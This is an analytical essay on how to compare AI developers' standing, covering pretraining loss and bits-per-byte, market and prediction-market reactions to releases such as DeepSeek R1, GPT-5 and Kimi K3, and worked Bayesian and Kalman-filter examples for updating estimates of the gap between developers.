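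Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses progress outside pretraining, and OpenAI's own models show that this progress can be large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, even though GPT-4 was almost three years older. OpenAI's best ECI score rose by more than 20 points over the same period, largely because of reasoning and other post-training. A forecaster who saw only the losses would have thought that OpenAI was not improving, even though it led the index.

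The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. This is evidence against the guess that GPT-5.4 shares GPT-5.2's base, unless OpenAI pretrained the same network further. The chart also includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. This is unusually direct evidence of OpenAI's underlying standing, because it shows that OpenAI had a better base model than any it was selling.

### Why different companies' losses are hard to compare

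Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose Alder's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and Birch's splits it into 200. Suppose also that their models predict the file equally well, so the sum of −ln p is 200 for both. Alder reports a loss of 200/250 = 0.80, while Birch reports 200/200 = 1.00. The difference is about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5, although neither model is better.

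This could affect OpenAI's own chart, since the company changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the chart doesn't correct for the change and the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of GPT-4's 0.91. The apparent standstill after GPT-4 could therefore hide some progress.

Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the problem:

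bits per byte = L × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Both Alder and Birch score 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this unit for future comparisons. Microsoft did not need the unit for its own model, MAI-2 Base, because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a rare direct comparison of two companies' pretraining, but it does not show which company would make the better product from its base model.

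Bits per byte does not correct for differences in training data. If Alder trains mostly on code and Birch mostly on scientific papers, Alder will probably be better at predicting code and Birch at predicting papers. OpenAI's test may favour OpenAI, because its training data is more likely to contain code similar to OpenAI's own. Pachocki notes that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

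It may be possible to convert losses on one dataset into losses on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) found that pairs of losses follow a simple curve,

L₁ − E₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ,

where E₀ and E₁ are the lowest losses attainable in each case, and K and κ are constants fitted to the data. The predictions held up at 20 times the computing power of the largest runs used to fit the curve. To use this between companies, each developer would have to publish losses for a series of models, and one result per company would not be enough.

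The lowest attainable loss on OpenAI's test is also unknown, so it is hard to convert a gap in loss into months. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 is 20% of the possible improvement if the lowest attainable loss is 0.60, but only 8% if it is 0.30.

Anthropic had published no comparable figures by late November. It had recently gone public, and thezvi notes that securities rules restricted what it could safely say until 14 December, so the lack of figures is not evidence that its base models are worse.

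## How forecasters and markets have reacted to single releases

Opinions about which developer leads can change sharply after one release, as they did after DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Later releases show whether those changes were sensible.

### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

At the start of 2025, investors expected leading AI models to need ever more chips. OpenAI's best public model was o1, and it had shown the stronger o3 in December. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January and charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. R1's published scores in maths and science were about level with o1's, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank.

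Share prices hardly reacted until 24 January. On the 27th, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US app store and the chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in value, as *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes. Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, while those of Meta, whose Llama models were also open-weight, rose by 1.9%. Taboga's explanation, that investors thought cheap training would reduce demand for chips, fits these moves better than a fear that DeepSeek was overtaking American developers. If that had been investors' main fear, Meta should have fallen too.

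Some of this was a late reaction to information that was already public. DeepSeek had published the most striking figure, a cost of about $5.6 million to train R1's base model, in a technical report on 27 December. That figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

The fear about chips proved wrong, at least for the next year. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) calls OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January, a response to R1. R1 may have affected the timing, but OpenAI can't have built the model in the eleven days between the two releases.

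DeepSeek's later V3.1 model gives a rough upper limit for R1's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). V3.1 scored 138.5, and with reasoning on it did about as well in DeepSeek's own tests as an improved version of R1. If Epoch tested V3.1 with reasoning on, the original R1 was probably at least four points behind o1, which is more than three months of progress. In September 2026, DeepSeek was still about seven points behind the leader.

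### GPT-5, August 2025

Expectations for GPT-5 were very high, partly because GPT-4 had improved so much on GPT-3. On 7 August, the day GPT-5 was released, *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) asked whether the model could make OpenAI the undisputed leader again, and for how long.

The technology analyst Evans wrote that GPT-5 had put OpenAI back at the top of the benchmarks but was not really a major advance. Many users were harsher, complaining about usage limits, the loss of older models, and faults in the router, the software that selects which version of GPT-5 answers a question. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that policymakers in Washington were starting to treat the model as a failure and a sign that AI progress was slowing.

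Mowshowitz argued that people had overrated R1 and were now underrating GPT-5 for mirror-image reasons.

| Cause | R1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| First experience | A clean app that showed the model's reasoning went viral | Usage limits, missing models and a faulty router |
| Style | A new style made the model seem better than it was | Users missed GPT-4o's flattery, and many judged the default version instead of the stronger Thinking version |
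| Timing | It came out at a favourable point in the sequence of releases | It followed an Anthropic release, and o1 and o3 had already delivered the most impressive gains |
| Effort behind it | People overlooked that DeepSeek was following others quickly and had skipped safety testing | People assumed that OpenAI had used far more computing power than it had |
| Story | Chinese momentum | OpenAI's loss of momentum |
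| Who spread the story | People who expect open models to win | People who thought OpenAI was floundering |

ECI scores support him on OpenAI's rank. At the start of September 2025, OpenAI led its closest rival, xAI (now SpaceXAI), by about three points. It stayed first until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, 103 days after GPT-5 came out.

The case is weaker on the size of the improvement. GPT-5 was probably only two or three points better than o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. At the usual pace, it would have been more than four points better. A trend line of 15 points a year starting from o1-mini predicts GPT-5's actual score of 150, but one starting from o1 predicts almost 153. So GPT-5 was a normal or slightly disappointing improvement that kept OpenAI in first place. Users had some reason to be disappointed, but the size of the improvement was poor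 evidence that OpenAI had fallen behind.

Nobody has measured how much each of Mowshowitz's causes contributed, and he chose them after seeing the reactions. Several concern the product, and a product fault such as a broken router can make a model unpleasant to use for a week without changing what its developer can build.

Pessimism about OpenAI had faded by late April 2026. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, published then, says OpenAI looked unstoppable until the previous autumn, when Google became the company to beat. Anthropic replaced Google by spring, and GPT-5.5 had just revived OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI was first on the ECI for nearly all of that time. But Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally since February, so popular opinion that spring may have reflected the developers' actual standing better than the index did. If so, it was partly luck, since Axios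 attributes Anthropic's reputation to its revenue and its coding tool.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Before Kimi K3, many observers thought Chinese AI was about six months behind. Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot Launches Kimi K3* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai), had already weakened that consensus. Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, according to Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026).

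Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 17 July, Hong Kong time. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* describes K3's performance as a surprise to the market. Its cost caused no shock this time. Running the index on K3 cost 29% less than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but nearly four times as much as on xAI's Grok 4.5.

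Investors reacted the same day, sending Zhipu's shares down 28.5% and MiniMax's down 15.6% by the close, according to Sina's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026). Taboga compares price changes over slightly longer periods with those after R1's release.

| Share or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
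| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not available | −35.1% |

The broad market fell equally far after both releases, but the largest losses shifted from chipmakers after R1 to rival developers after K3. Investors seem to have treated R1 as news about the cost of AI and K3 as news about competition. Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, chip shares were also already falling, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again.

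Zhipu's fall in share price is hard to attribute to the model alone. The shares fell 35.1% over two days and 28.5% on the second day, which implies a fall of about 9% on the first, probably before anyone in Hong Kong had seen the model. They had already lost more than a quarter of their June value before the 17th. Only about 13.5% of Zhipu's shares trade freely, so modest buying or selling can move the price a long way. *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock* (2026) lists a fall of more than 17% during a sell-off of chip shares in early July and a one-day rise of 33% in June, after JPMorgan raised its price target.

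The surprise in K3's ability was small compared with the fall in Zhipu's price. Epoch's September table gives Moonshot's best model, presumably K3, a score of about 157. The trend line from GPT-5 had reached 164 when K3 came out, so K3 was about five and a half months behind it. Moonshot's previous two models had been about seven months behind, and the same lag would have given K3 a score of 155. K3 beat that simple forecast by about two points, which is hardly more than the typical error in one score.

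Estimates for private companies were even less reliable. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reports an analyst's statement that K3 had cut his firm's valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by a total of $314 billion. Futures on the two companies, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell only 5.0% and 1.8%. Even if both had fallen 5%, the companies would together have had to be worth more than $6 trillion to lose $314 billion.

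Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after K3. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* attributes the improvement mainly to more post-training. According to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*, Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, though the company was still worth roughly $80 billion. It had therefore regained about half of what it lost on 17 July. Analysts thought the fall that day came from investors taking profits before the company's results.

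In February, by contrast, Zhipu's shares had risen 30% after it released GLM-5, as CNBC's *Zhipu leads rally in Chinese AI stocks, surging 30%* reports. The share price change on release day is evidently a poor measure of a new model's quality. *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026) reports that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell sharply again in October when their rival Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Investors were right that Moonshot's K3 was better than Zhipu's public model, and Artificial Analysis still ranked Moonshot just ahead of Zhipu in early September. But Zhipu's share price fell as if the company had suffered lasting damage. A month after the fall, Zhipu had a stronger model and its shares had regained half of their lost value.

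### Betting on which company has the best model

Polymarket, a betting website, regularly offers contracts on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month. A contract pays $1 if the chosen company wins, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. For August 2025, the winner was the company with the highest score on LM Arena's text leaderboard at noon New York time on 31 August. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rule, under which the company that comes first in the alphabet wins a tie. The rule used the version of the leaderboard that doesn't correct for style, so a model could win votes with long or neatly formatted answers.

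Google won, according to Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?*, although OpenAI was more than four points ahead on the ECI. Both results can be correct, because voters' preferences in short conversations and scores on difficult benchmarks measure different things. Some bettors had paid as much as 52 cents for OpenAI, but Accrue doesn't date those trades, so it's unclear from them how the price moved when GPT-5 came out.

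These contracts concern released standing only. Suppose everyone knows that Birch has an unreleased model that would beat Alder's, but there is only a 20% chance that Birch will release it and the leaderboard will list it before the deadline. Alder's contract should cost about 80 cents, even though Birch is ahead in underlying standing. A change in a release date can therefore change the price without any news about either company's ability.

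On 25 April, prices for the end of June 2026 gave Google a 31.5% chance, according to Miller (2026) in *Google's New TPU Chips and the Competitive AI Landscape*. On 10 June, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, prices listed on the market-data site Struct implied about 6% for Google and 91% for Anthropic. Fable 5 probably explains part of Google's fall, but the two prices are 46 days apart, and Google's chances would have shrunk anyway as the deadline approached without a new flagship from the company.

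In mid-August 2026, the end-of-month contract for Anthropic cost 97 cents, against two cents for OpenAI and one for Google, according to Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August*. On the ECI, Anthropic was less than a point ahead of OpenAI. Bettors could reasonably be almost certain about the leaderboard even though it was unclear which company was really ahead.

Some listed prices are hardly forecasts, because little or no money has been traded at them. Bettors had traded only a few thousand dollars' worth of those August contracts. In Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, four options had prices of 49%, 48%, 26% and 26% before anyone had traded. Those prices add up to 149%, even though only one option could win.

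Prices can also move before a release because someone has inside information. *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (Drew) reports that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. If informed bettors have already moved the price, the change on release day understates how much the release changed people's estimates.

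There is no good public record of how often the favourite has won these markets. A useful record would compare the price at a fixed time, such as 30 days before each deadline, with the result. Even that would take years to become informative. If the favourites in 12 monthly markets each had an 84% chance of winning, about ten should win, but nine or eleven wins would also be unsurprising. A run of wins by one company would be even weaker evidence, because the same model can win several months in a row.

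### Studies of share prices after many releases

Averaging over many releases can reduce the effect of unrelated news. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 29 releases from leading developers and 36 others. They measured how closely each company's share price had followed growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. They then compared the companies whose share prices had followed it most and least closely.

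The most exposed companies gained 1.7% more than the least exposed over the five days around leading developers' releases. The difference fell to 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns, and was only weakly significant. Other releases had smaller effects. The exposed companies also did about 0.34% better in weeks without a major release, so not all of the gain comes from news about models. The result suggests that investors expect leading releases to benefit certain kinds of company, but it doesn't show which AI developer they think is ahead.

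*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) compares how technology companies' shares performed around 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases from late 2022 to August 2025, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. When the 2025 releases are included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open-weight releases. Many of the differences were not statistically significant.

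No good study measures how a release changes the market's view of the company that made it. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had no listed shares when they released the three models above, so investors' reactions were visible only in the share prices of suppliers, rivals and part-owners. Google's parent, Alphabet, is listed, but its share price also depends on advertising and cloud computing. Anthropic's recent stock market listing may make better studies possible, although its share price will also respond to revenue, costs and interest rates.

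### Forecasts before and after a release

The best before-and-after record concerns the pace of AI as a whole. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised 2026) compares the median Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will appear 15 days before and 15 days after each of 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The forecast date moved earlier in 17 cases and later in 13. That is close to what chance would produce, so a major release did not reliably make forecasters expect general AI sooner.

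Andrews and Farboodi mainly wanted to know whether investors took news of model releases seriously. They found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. This is puzzling because, in standard theory, yields rise when people expect much faster growth.

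Björkegren, by contrast, found that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open-weight ones, and that it made no meaningful difference whether the Metaculus date had moved earlier or later. The studies cover different releases and both samples are small, so it is uncertain whether bond investors were responding to the pace of AI, to who would benefit from it, or to something else.

Neither study provides much evidence about where a single developer ranks. A Metaculus forecast of the first general AI system can move earlier after a Google release because forecasters think every developer is progressing faster, even if they think Google is falling behind. Releases also come too close together for a 15-day comparison to separate their effects. Andrews and Farboodi's list for 2025 has xAI's Grok 4.1 on 17 November and Google's Gemini 3 Pro the next day.

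The two kinds of forecast can also move in opposite directions. After GPT-5, someone who had expected a larger step from every developer could have pushed back their date for general AI while raising their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would stay ahead. Many people in August 2025 instead treated their disappointment about the pace as evidence against OpenAI.

Betting prices seem to be the only good published record of forecasters' probabilities for a developer's rank just before and after a release. Commentators usually say that a company is "back" or has "lost its lead" without giving a number or a date, so readers can't calculate how far they changed their minds or whether they were right to.

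## How to calculate the change a single release warrants

Bayesian updating is a rule for combining what a forecaster believed before a release with what the release showed. The forecaster starts with a prior, the range of plausible values beforehand, and ends with a posterior, the range that remains plausible afterwards. The examples below estimate the gap in underlying standing between two developers, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The inputs are illustrative unless the text names a source.

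### The formula

Let g be Alder's underlying level minus Birch's. Before the release, the forecaster describes g by a normal curve with mean m and variance P (the standard deviation squared). After the release, Alder's best public model leads Birch's by y points. That lead equals g plus an error with mean zero and variance R.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior at each possible gap is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of seeing y if that gap were the true one:

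p(g | y) ∝ exp(−½ × [(g − m)² / P + (y − g)² / R]).

An appendix to *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) works through the algebra. Expanding both squares and collecting the terms in g gives another normal curve. Its mean is an average of m and y, with weights proportional to 1/P and 1/R, and its variance is 1 / (1/P + 1/R). The same result is easier to use in this form:

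w = P / (P + R)

revised gap = m + w × (y − m)

revised variance = (1 − w) × P.

The weight on the new result, w, rises from near 0 to near 1 as the forecaster's prior confidence falls or the result becomes more precise.

The error combines measurement error with release-specific variation from timing, base model or tuning. If the two are independent, R is the sum of their variances.

### A lead of six points

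Suppose the forecaster thinks Alder and Birch are equally likely to be ahead. Alder then releases a model that beats Birch's best by six points.

| Illustrative input | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Gap before the release, centred on 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Measurement error | 2 | 4 |
| Release-specific variation | 4 | 16 |

The error variance is 4 + 16 = 20, so

w = 16 / (16 + 20) = 0.44

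revised gap = 0 + 0.44 × 6 = 2.7 points

revised variance = 0.56 × 16 = 8.9.

The revised standard deviation is the square root of 8.9, or 3.0 points. The revised gap is 0.89 standard deviations above zero so, assuming a normal distribution, the chance that Alder is ahead rises from 50% to 81%. At 15 points a year, the visible lead is almost five months and the revised estimate is about two months.

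A forecaster who counted only measurement error would use R = 4. The weight would then be 0.80, the revised gap would be 4.8 points with a standard deviation of 1.8, and Alder's chance of being ahead would be over 99%. That is a good estimate of the chance that Alder's public model is better than Birch's, but a poor estimate of the chance that Alder is the stronger developer.

### Where the inputs could come from

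Epoch AI's error intervals imply that measurement error has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points per score for recent leading models. For the gap between two models' scores, the standard deviation is then about 2.5 points if their errors are independent and 1.8 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. These figures are probably lower limits, because Epoch AI's formula has a noise term for each benchmark but none for an error that raises all of one model's scores together, as tuning to benchmarks might.

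Epoch's scores are otherwise convenient here because a forecaster can add a prior about Alder and Birch without counting the same expectations twice. Epoch AI treats every capability within a very wide range as equally likely before it sees the results, and it ignores release dates and developers' names.

Past gaps between developers can suggest the prior variance. In Epoch AI's December 2025 table, the best public models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI score 154.0, 152.0, 149.9 and 147.4. The root mean square of the six gaps is 4.0 points. These gaps between public models include measurement error and release-specific variation as well as any difference between the developers. With the illustrative inputs, such gaps should have a standard deviation of √(16 + 20), or 6 points. The inputs therefore imply a more uneven and noisier field than the one at the end of 2025, although choosing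 the four leading developers also makes the gaps look small.

The same table gives a rough estimate of how much releases vary. One way to get it is to draw a line rising 15 points a year through each developer's releases, counting only those that raised its best score, and measure how far they scatter around the line. From September 2024 to December 2025, the standard deviation was 1.6 points for Anthropic, 1.9 for OpenAI and 2.5 for Google. The standard deviation for the gap between two of these companies is therefore 2.5 to 3.2 points, including measurement error, compared with 4.5 in the example. The true figure is probably higher, because this method leaves out disappointing releases and can't detect an advantage that several releases share through one base model.

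If the visible gaps have a variance of 16, and half of it is error, then P and R are both 8. The six-point lead would then give a revised gap of 3.0 points and a 93% chance that Alder is ahead. The other set of inputs gives nearly the same revised gap but a noticeably different probability.

Developers explain less of the variation in a much larger sample. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), training compute accounts for 32% of the variation in performance across all language models, lasting differences between companies for 14–34%, and factors specific to each model for 32–47%. Companies therefore account for between 23% and 52% of the variation due to companies or individual models. The example uses 50%.

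That range may be too low for this purpose, because the study counts compute separately, and a company's ability to afford more compute is part of its underlying standing. The study's model-specific share also includes company innovations that come and go. The range is still a useful warning against treating most of a good result as a lasting property of the company.

### The same lead a year later

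To forecast the gap a year ahead, the forecaster has to assume how much of today's gap will remain and how much new variation will appear. Suppose half of it remains and new changes have a standard deviation of 5 points:

expected gap = 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.3 points

variance = 0.5² × 8.9 + 5² = 27.2.

The standard deviation is 5.2, and the chance that Alder will be ahead falls from 81% to about 60%.

Nearly all the uncertainty about next year's gap comes from changes during the year, so knowing today's gap more precisely would hardly improve the forecast. If the forecaster knew that Alder led by exactly 2.7 points today, its chance of leading next year would still be about 60%. Even a true lead of six points today would raise that chance to only 73%.

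These are chances of being ahead in underlying standing. A bet on which company will have the higher public score next year also depends on the error in that comparison. If that error adds 20 units of variance, Alder's chance falls to 58%.

There is no direct estimate of how much of a gap remains after a year. Raman and colleagues found a catch-up rate of 0.48, which looks similar, but it concerns gaps within subjects such as coding and maths, and how much a developer gains from one model to the next. The new changes of 5 points are rather large for a prior of 4. If they recurred every year, the typical gap would settle at 5.8 points. New changes of 3.5 points would keep it at 4 and give Alder a 64% chance.

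### A second release on the same base or a new one

Suppose Alder releases another model, and Alder's average lead across the two releases is again six points. For simplicity, suppose also that the underlying gap stays the same between the releases and that Birch's level is already well known, so all of the error comes from Alder's models. Of the 16 units of release-specific variance, 12 come from the base model and four from tuning and timing.

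Averaging two results halves the variance of any error that is independent between them, but leaves an error they share unchanged. If both models use one base,

error variance = 12 + (4 + 4) / 2 = 16

w = 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.50

revised gap = 0.50 × 6 = 3.0 points.

The brackets contain the variance from tuning and timing and the variance from measurement. If the second model has a new base, the base errors are independent too:

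error variance = (12 + 4 + 4) / 2 = 10

w = 16 / (16 + 10) = 0.62

revised gap = 0.62 × 6 = 3.7 points.

So if the second release shares a base with the first, it adds 0.3 points to the estimate and raises Alder's chance of being ahead from 81% to 86%. If it has a new base, it adds 1.0 points and raises the chance from 81% to 93%.

The difference grows with every release, as the revised gaps below show. They assume that the average lead stays at six points.

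| Number of releases | All on one base | Each on a new base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Unlimited | 3.4 | 6.0 |

A forecaster who has seen a long run of strong models on one base may therefore still be unsure whether the developer is good at making models or once made a very good base. Even an unlimited number of releases on that base would not remove the 12 units of variance they share.

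### The Kalman filter

A forecaster who follows the field for years has to make this kind of calculation repeatedly. The Kalman filter is the standard method. Engineers use it to track vehicles from noisy position readings, and it repeats two steps. It first predicts where the unknown quantity should be now, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Chiani, Petris and Win (2026), in *A simple derivation of the Kalman filter*, give a correction that amounts to

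new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − predicted measurement).

K, the Kalman gain, is the same as w in the examples above. The part in brackets, which engineers call the innovation, is the difference between the measurement and its predicted value. Only this difference changes the estimate. The forecaster doesn't need to keep the full history, because the latest estimate and its variance contain everything useful from earlier results.

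Suppose that a year after Alder's six-point lead, both developers have released models on new bases and Birch leads by two points. The forecaster had predicted that Alder would lead by 1.3 points, with a variance of 27.2, so the surprise is −3.3. The weight is 27.2 / (27.2 + 20), or 0.58. The new estimate is 1.3 − 0.58 × 3.3, which puts Birch 0.6 points ahead and gives Alder a 43% chance of leading. The weight is higher than the 0.44 of a year earlier because a year of unknown changes has made the forecaster less sure.

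Chiani and colleagues point out that this simple version requires the errors at different times to be uncorrelated. Releases that share a base don't meet that condition. If the forecaster applied the simple version to Alder's two releases on one base, the estimate would rise to 3.7 points instead of 3.0. To correct this, the forecaster can treat the quality of the base as a second unknown and estimate it along with the gap.

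After Alder's first release, the forecaster divides the six-point lead in proportion to the variances:

| Source of the lead | Variance | Share of the six points |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying gap | 16 | 2.7 |
| Base model | 12 | 2.0 |
| Tuning, timing and measurement | 8 | 1.3 |

Another model on the same base has an expected lead of 4.7 points, 2.7 from the underlying gap and 2.0 from the base. If it leads by six, the surprise is only 1.3 points. A quarter of that goes to the underlying gap, which rises to 3.0. A model on a new base has an expected lead of only the 2.7 points from the gap, so the same lead is a surprise of 3.3. The gap's weight is then 0.31, which raises it to 3.7. Both answers match those from averaging the two releases.

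A forecaster can also use new results to revise estimates of the past, a calculation called smoothing. In the earlier example, Birch's later lead reduces the estimate of Alder's advantage a year before from 2.7 points to 2.4, and the chance that Alder was ahead then from 81% to 79%. The change is small because the forecaster expected the gap to shift a lot during the year, so Birch's later lead is weak evidence that people were wrong about Alder at the time.

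Chiani and colleagues note that people often choose the variances by trial and error, partly by checking the sizes of past surprises. The filter can respond too slowly if the forecaster assumes too little change in the underlying quantity, while assuming too much makes the estimates jump about with every measurement. Probabilities such as 81% depend on a normal curve, although the estimates don't.

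### When nobody knows whether the base is new

Outsiders often can't tell whether a new model has a new base. The forecaster can then treat the two possibilities as separate hypotheses. Suppose the two are equally likely before Alder's next release. If the base is new, the forecaster expects a gain of 8 points over Alder's previous model, with a standard deviation of 3. If the base is old, the expected gain is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2. Alder then gains 3 points.

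The height of each normal curve at 3 shows how well that hypothesis predicted the result. Leaving out a constant that both curves share,

new base: (1/3) × exp(−½ × ((3 − 8) / 3)²) = 0.083

old base: (1/2) × exp(−½ × ((3 − 3) / 2)²) = 0.500.

The odds were even, so the chance that the base is new is

0.083 / (0.083 + 0.500) = 14%.

A gain of about 5.5 points would have put the chance of a new base at 50%, and a gain of 8 would have raised it to 94%. Other evidence changes the starting odds. If a new tokenizer had already put the chance of a new base at 80%, a gain of 3 would have reduced it only to 40%.

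The gain of 3 is disappointing if the base is new, because it is 5 points below expectations. With a weight of 0.44 on the surprise, the forecaster would lower the estimate of Alder's underlying level by 2.2 points. On an old base, 3 points is exactly what the forecaster expected, so the estimate stays the same. If the forecaster's estimate of Alder's level did not depend on the base beforehand, the overall change is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

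0.14 × (−2.2) + 0.86 × 0 = −0.3 points.

A forecaster who assumes that every new model number means a new base would lower the estimate seven times as much, while one who assumes the base is old would overlook the small chance that Alder has pretrained a new base and gained little from it.

For OpenAI, the size of a gain has been much weaker evidence of a new base. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which probably had new bases, gained 3.8 and 2.4 points over the previous models, while GPT-5.4, which probably had an old base, gained 2.4. If the expected gains were 3.1 points for a new base and 2.4 for an old one, both with a standard deviation of 2.5, a gain of 3 would raise the chance of a new base only from 50% to 51%. The two-hypothesis method is most useful when a new base usually brings a much larger gain than an old one. Otherwise, company statements and tokenizers are better evidence. The expected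 gain should also depend on how long ago the previous model came out, since even a model on an old base should improve more in six months than in six weeks.

### Many benchmarks from one release

When a model wins on 20 benchmarks, all 20 results come from the same release, with the same base and tuning, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about its developer. Using many benchmarks can reduce measurement error, but not release-specific variation.

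Suppose each benchmark measures the lead with an error variance of 80. The average of 20 benchmarks has a measurement variance of 80 / 20 = 4, as in the six-point example, so the correct chance that Alder is ahead is still 81%. Treating the results as 20 independent releases would divide the release-specific variance by 20 as well, which would give a total error variance of only 4.8 and a chance of 99%.

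Even a perfect measurement would leave the 16 units of release-specific variance, so no number of benchmarks could raise the weight above 0.50 or the chance above 86%. A second release on another base, with the same lead, would raise the chance to 93%.

Benchmarks are not fully independent even as measurements. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty, which would roughly double the weight their method gives those questions without adding any data. In a simple average of four tests, splitting one would raise its share of the total from 25% to 40%. Similarly, a launch table with five coding tests may contain little more information than a table with two.

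A revised score is not a new result either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score can change because of new data on other models. OpenAI's lead over Google on two spring 2026 models grew from 2.8 points to 7.1 between editions. A forecaster should have replaced the old figure with the new one and repeated the calculation from the original prior. With the illustrative inputs, the estimated gap would rise from 1.2 points to 3.2. Treating the two figures as separate releases would count many of the same benchmark results twice.

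### Results that people already expected

The formula uses the difference between the result and the expectation, so a good result that people expected should change the estimate little. Suppose credible leaks had led the forecaster to expect Alder to lead by 5 points, with the same uncertainty as before. A lead of 6 is then only 1 point more than expected, and the estimate rises from 5.0 to 5.4. The same lead moved the estimate by 2.7 points when the forecaster had expected a tie.

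A result that matches expectations is still informative, because it narrows the range of plausible gaps. Here, the chance that Alder is ahead rises from 89% to 97%, although the estimated gap barely changes. The forecaster must set the prior before the release, however, because people who decide afterwards that they had always expected the result will underestimate how much it should change their minds.

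Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about two points higher than expected from how far its predecessors lagged. Giving that difference a weight of 0.44 would raise the estimate of Moonshot's underlying standing by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress. Even a weight of 1 would add only seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than a quarter in Zhipu's share price.

A forecaster also can't expect a coming release to raise the estimate on average. If all the likely results would make Alder look better, the forecaster already has a reason to raise the estimate and should do so now.

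### Breakthroughs and faulty tests

The normal curve has thin tails, so it assigns almost no probability to very large surprises. With the illustrative inputs, visible leads have a standard deviation of 6 points, and Alder should lead by 20 or more only about once in 2,300 comparisons. If Alder did lead by 20, the formula would still apply the usual weight of 0.44 and estimate an underlying gap of 8.9 points, whereas a sensible forecaster would start to doubt the assumptions.

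The forecaster can allow for this by mixing two curves. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the usual prior is right, so the gap has a standard deviation of 4 points, and a 5% chance that one developer has made a breakthrough, so the standard deviation is 15 points. The forecaster can then compare these hypotheses in the same way as a new and an old base. For a lead of six points, the chance of a breakthrough is only 3%, and the estimated gap rises from 2.7 points to 2.8. For a lead of 20 points, the chance is 70%, and the estimate rises from 8.9 points to 15.5.

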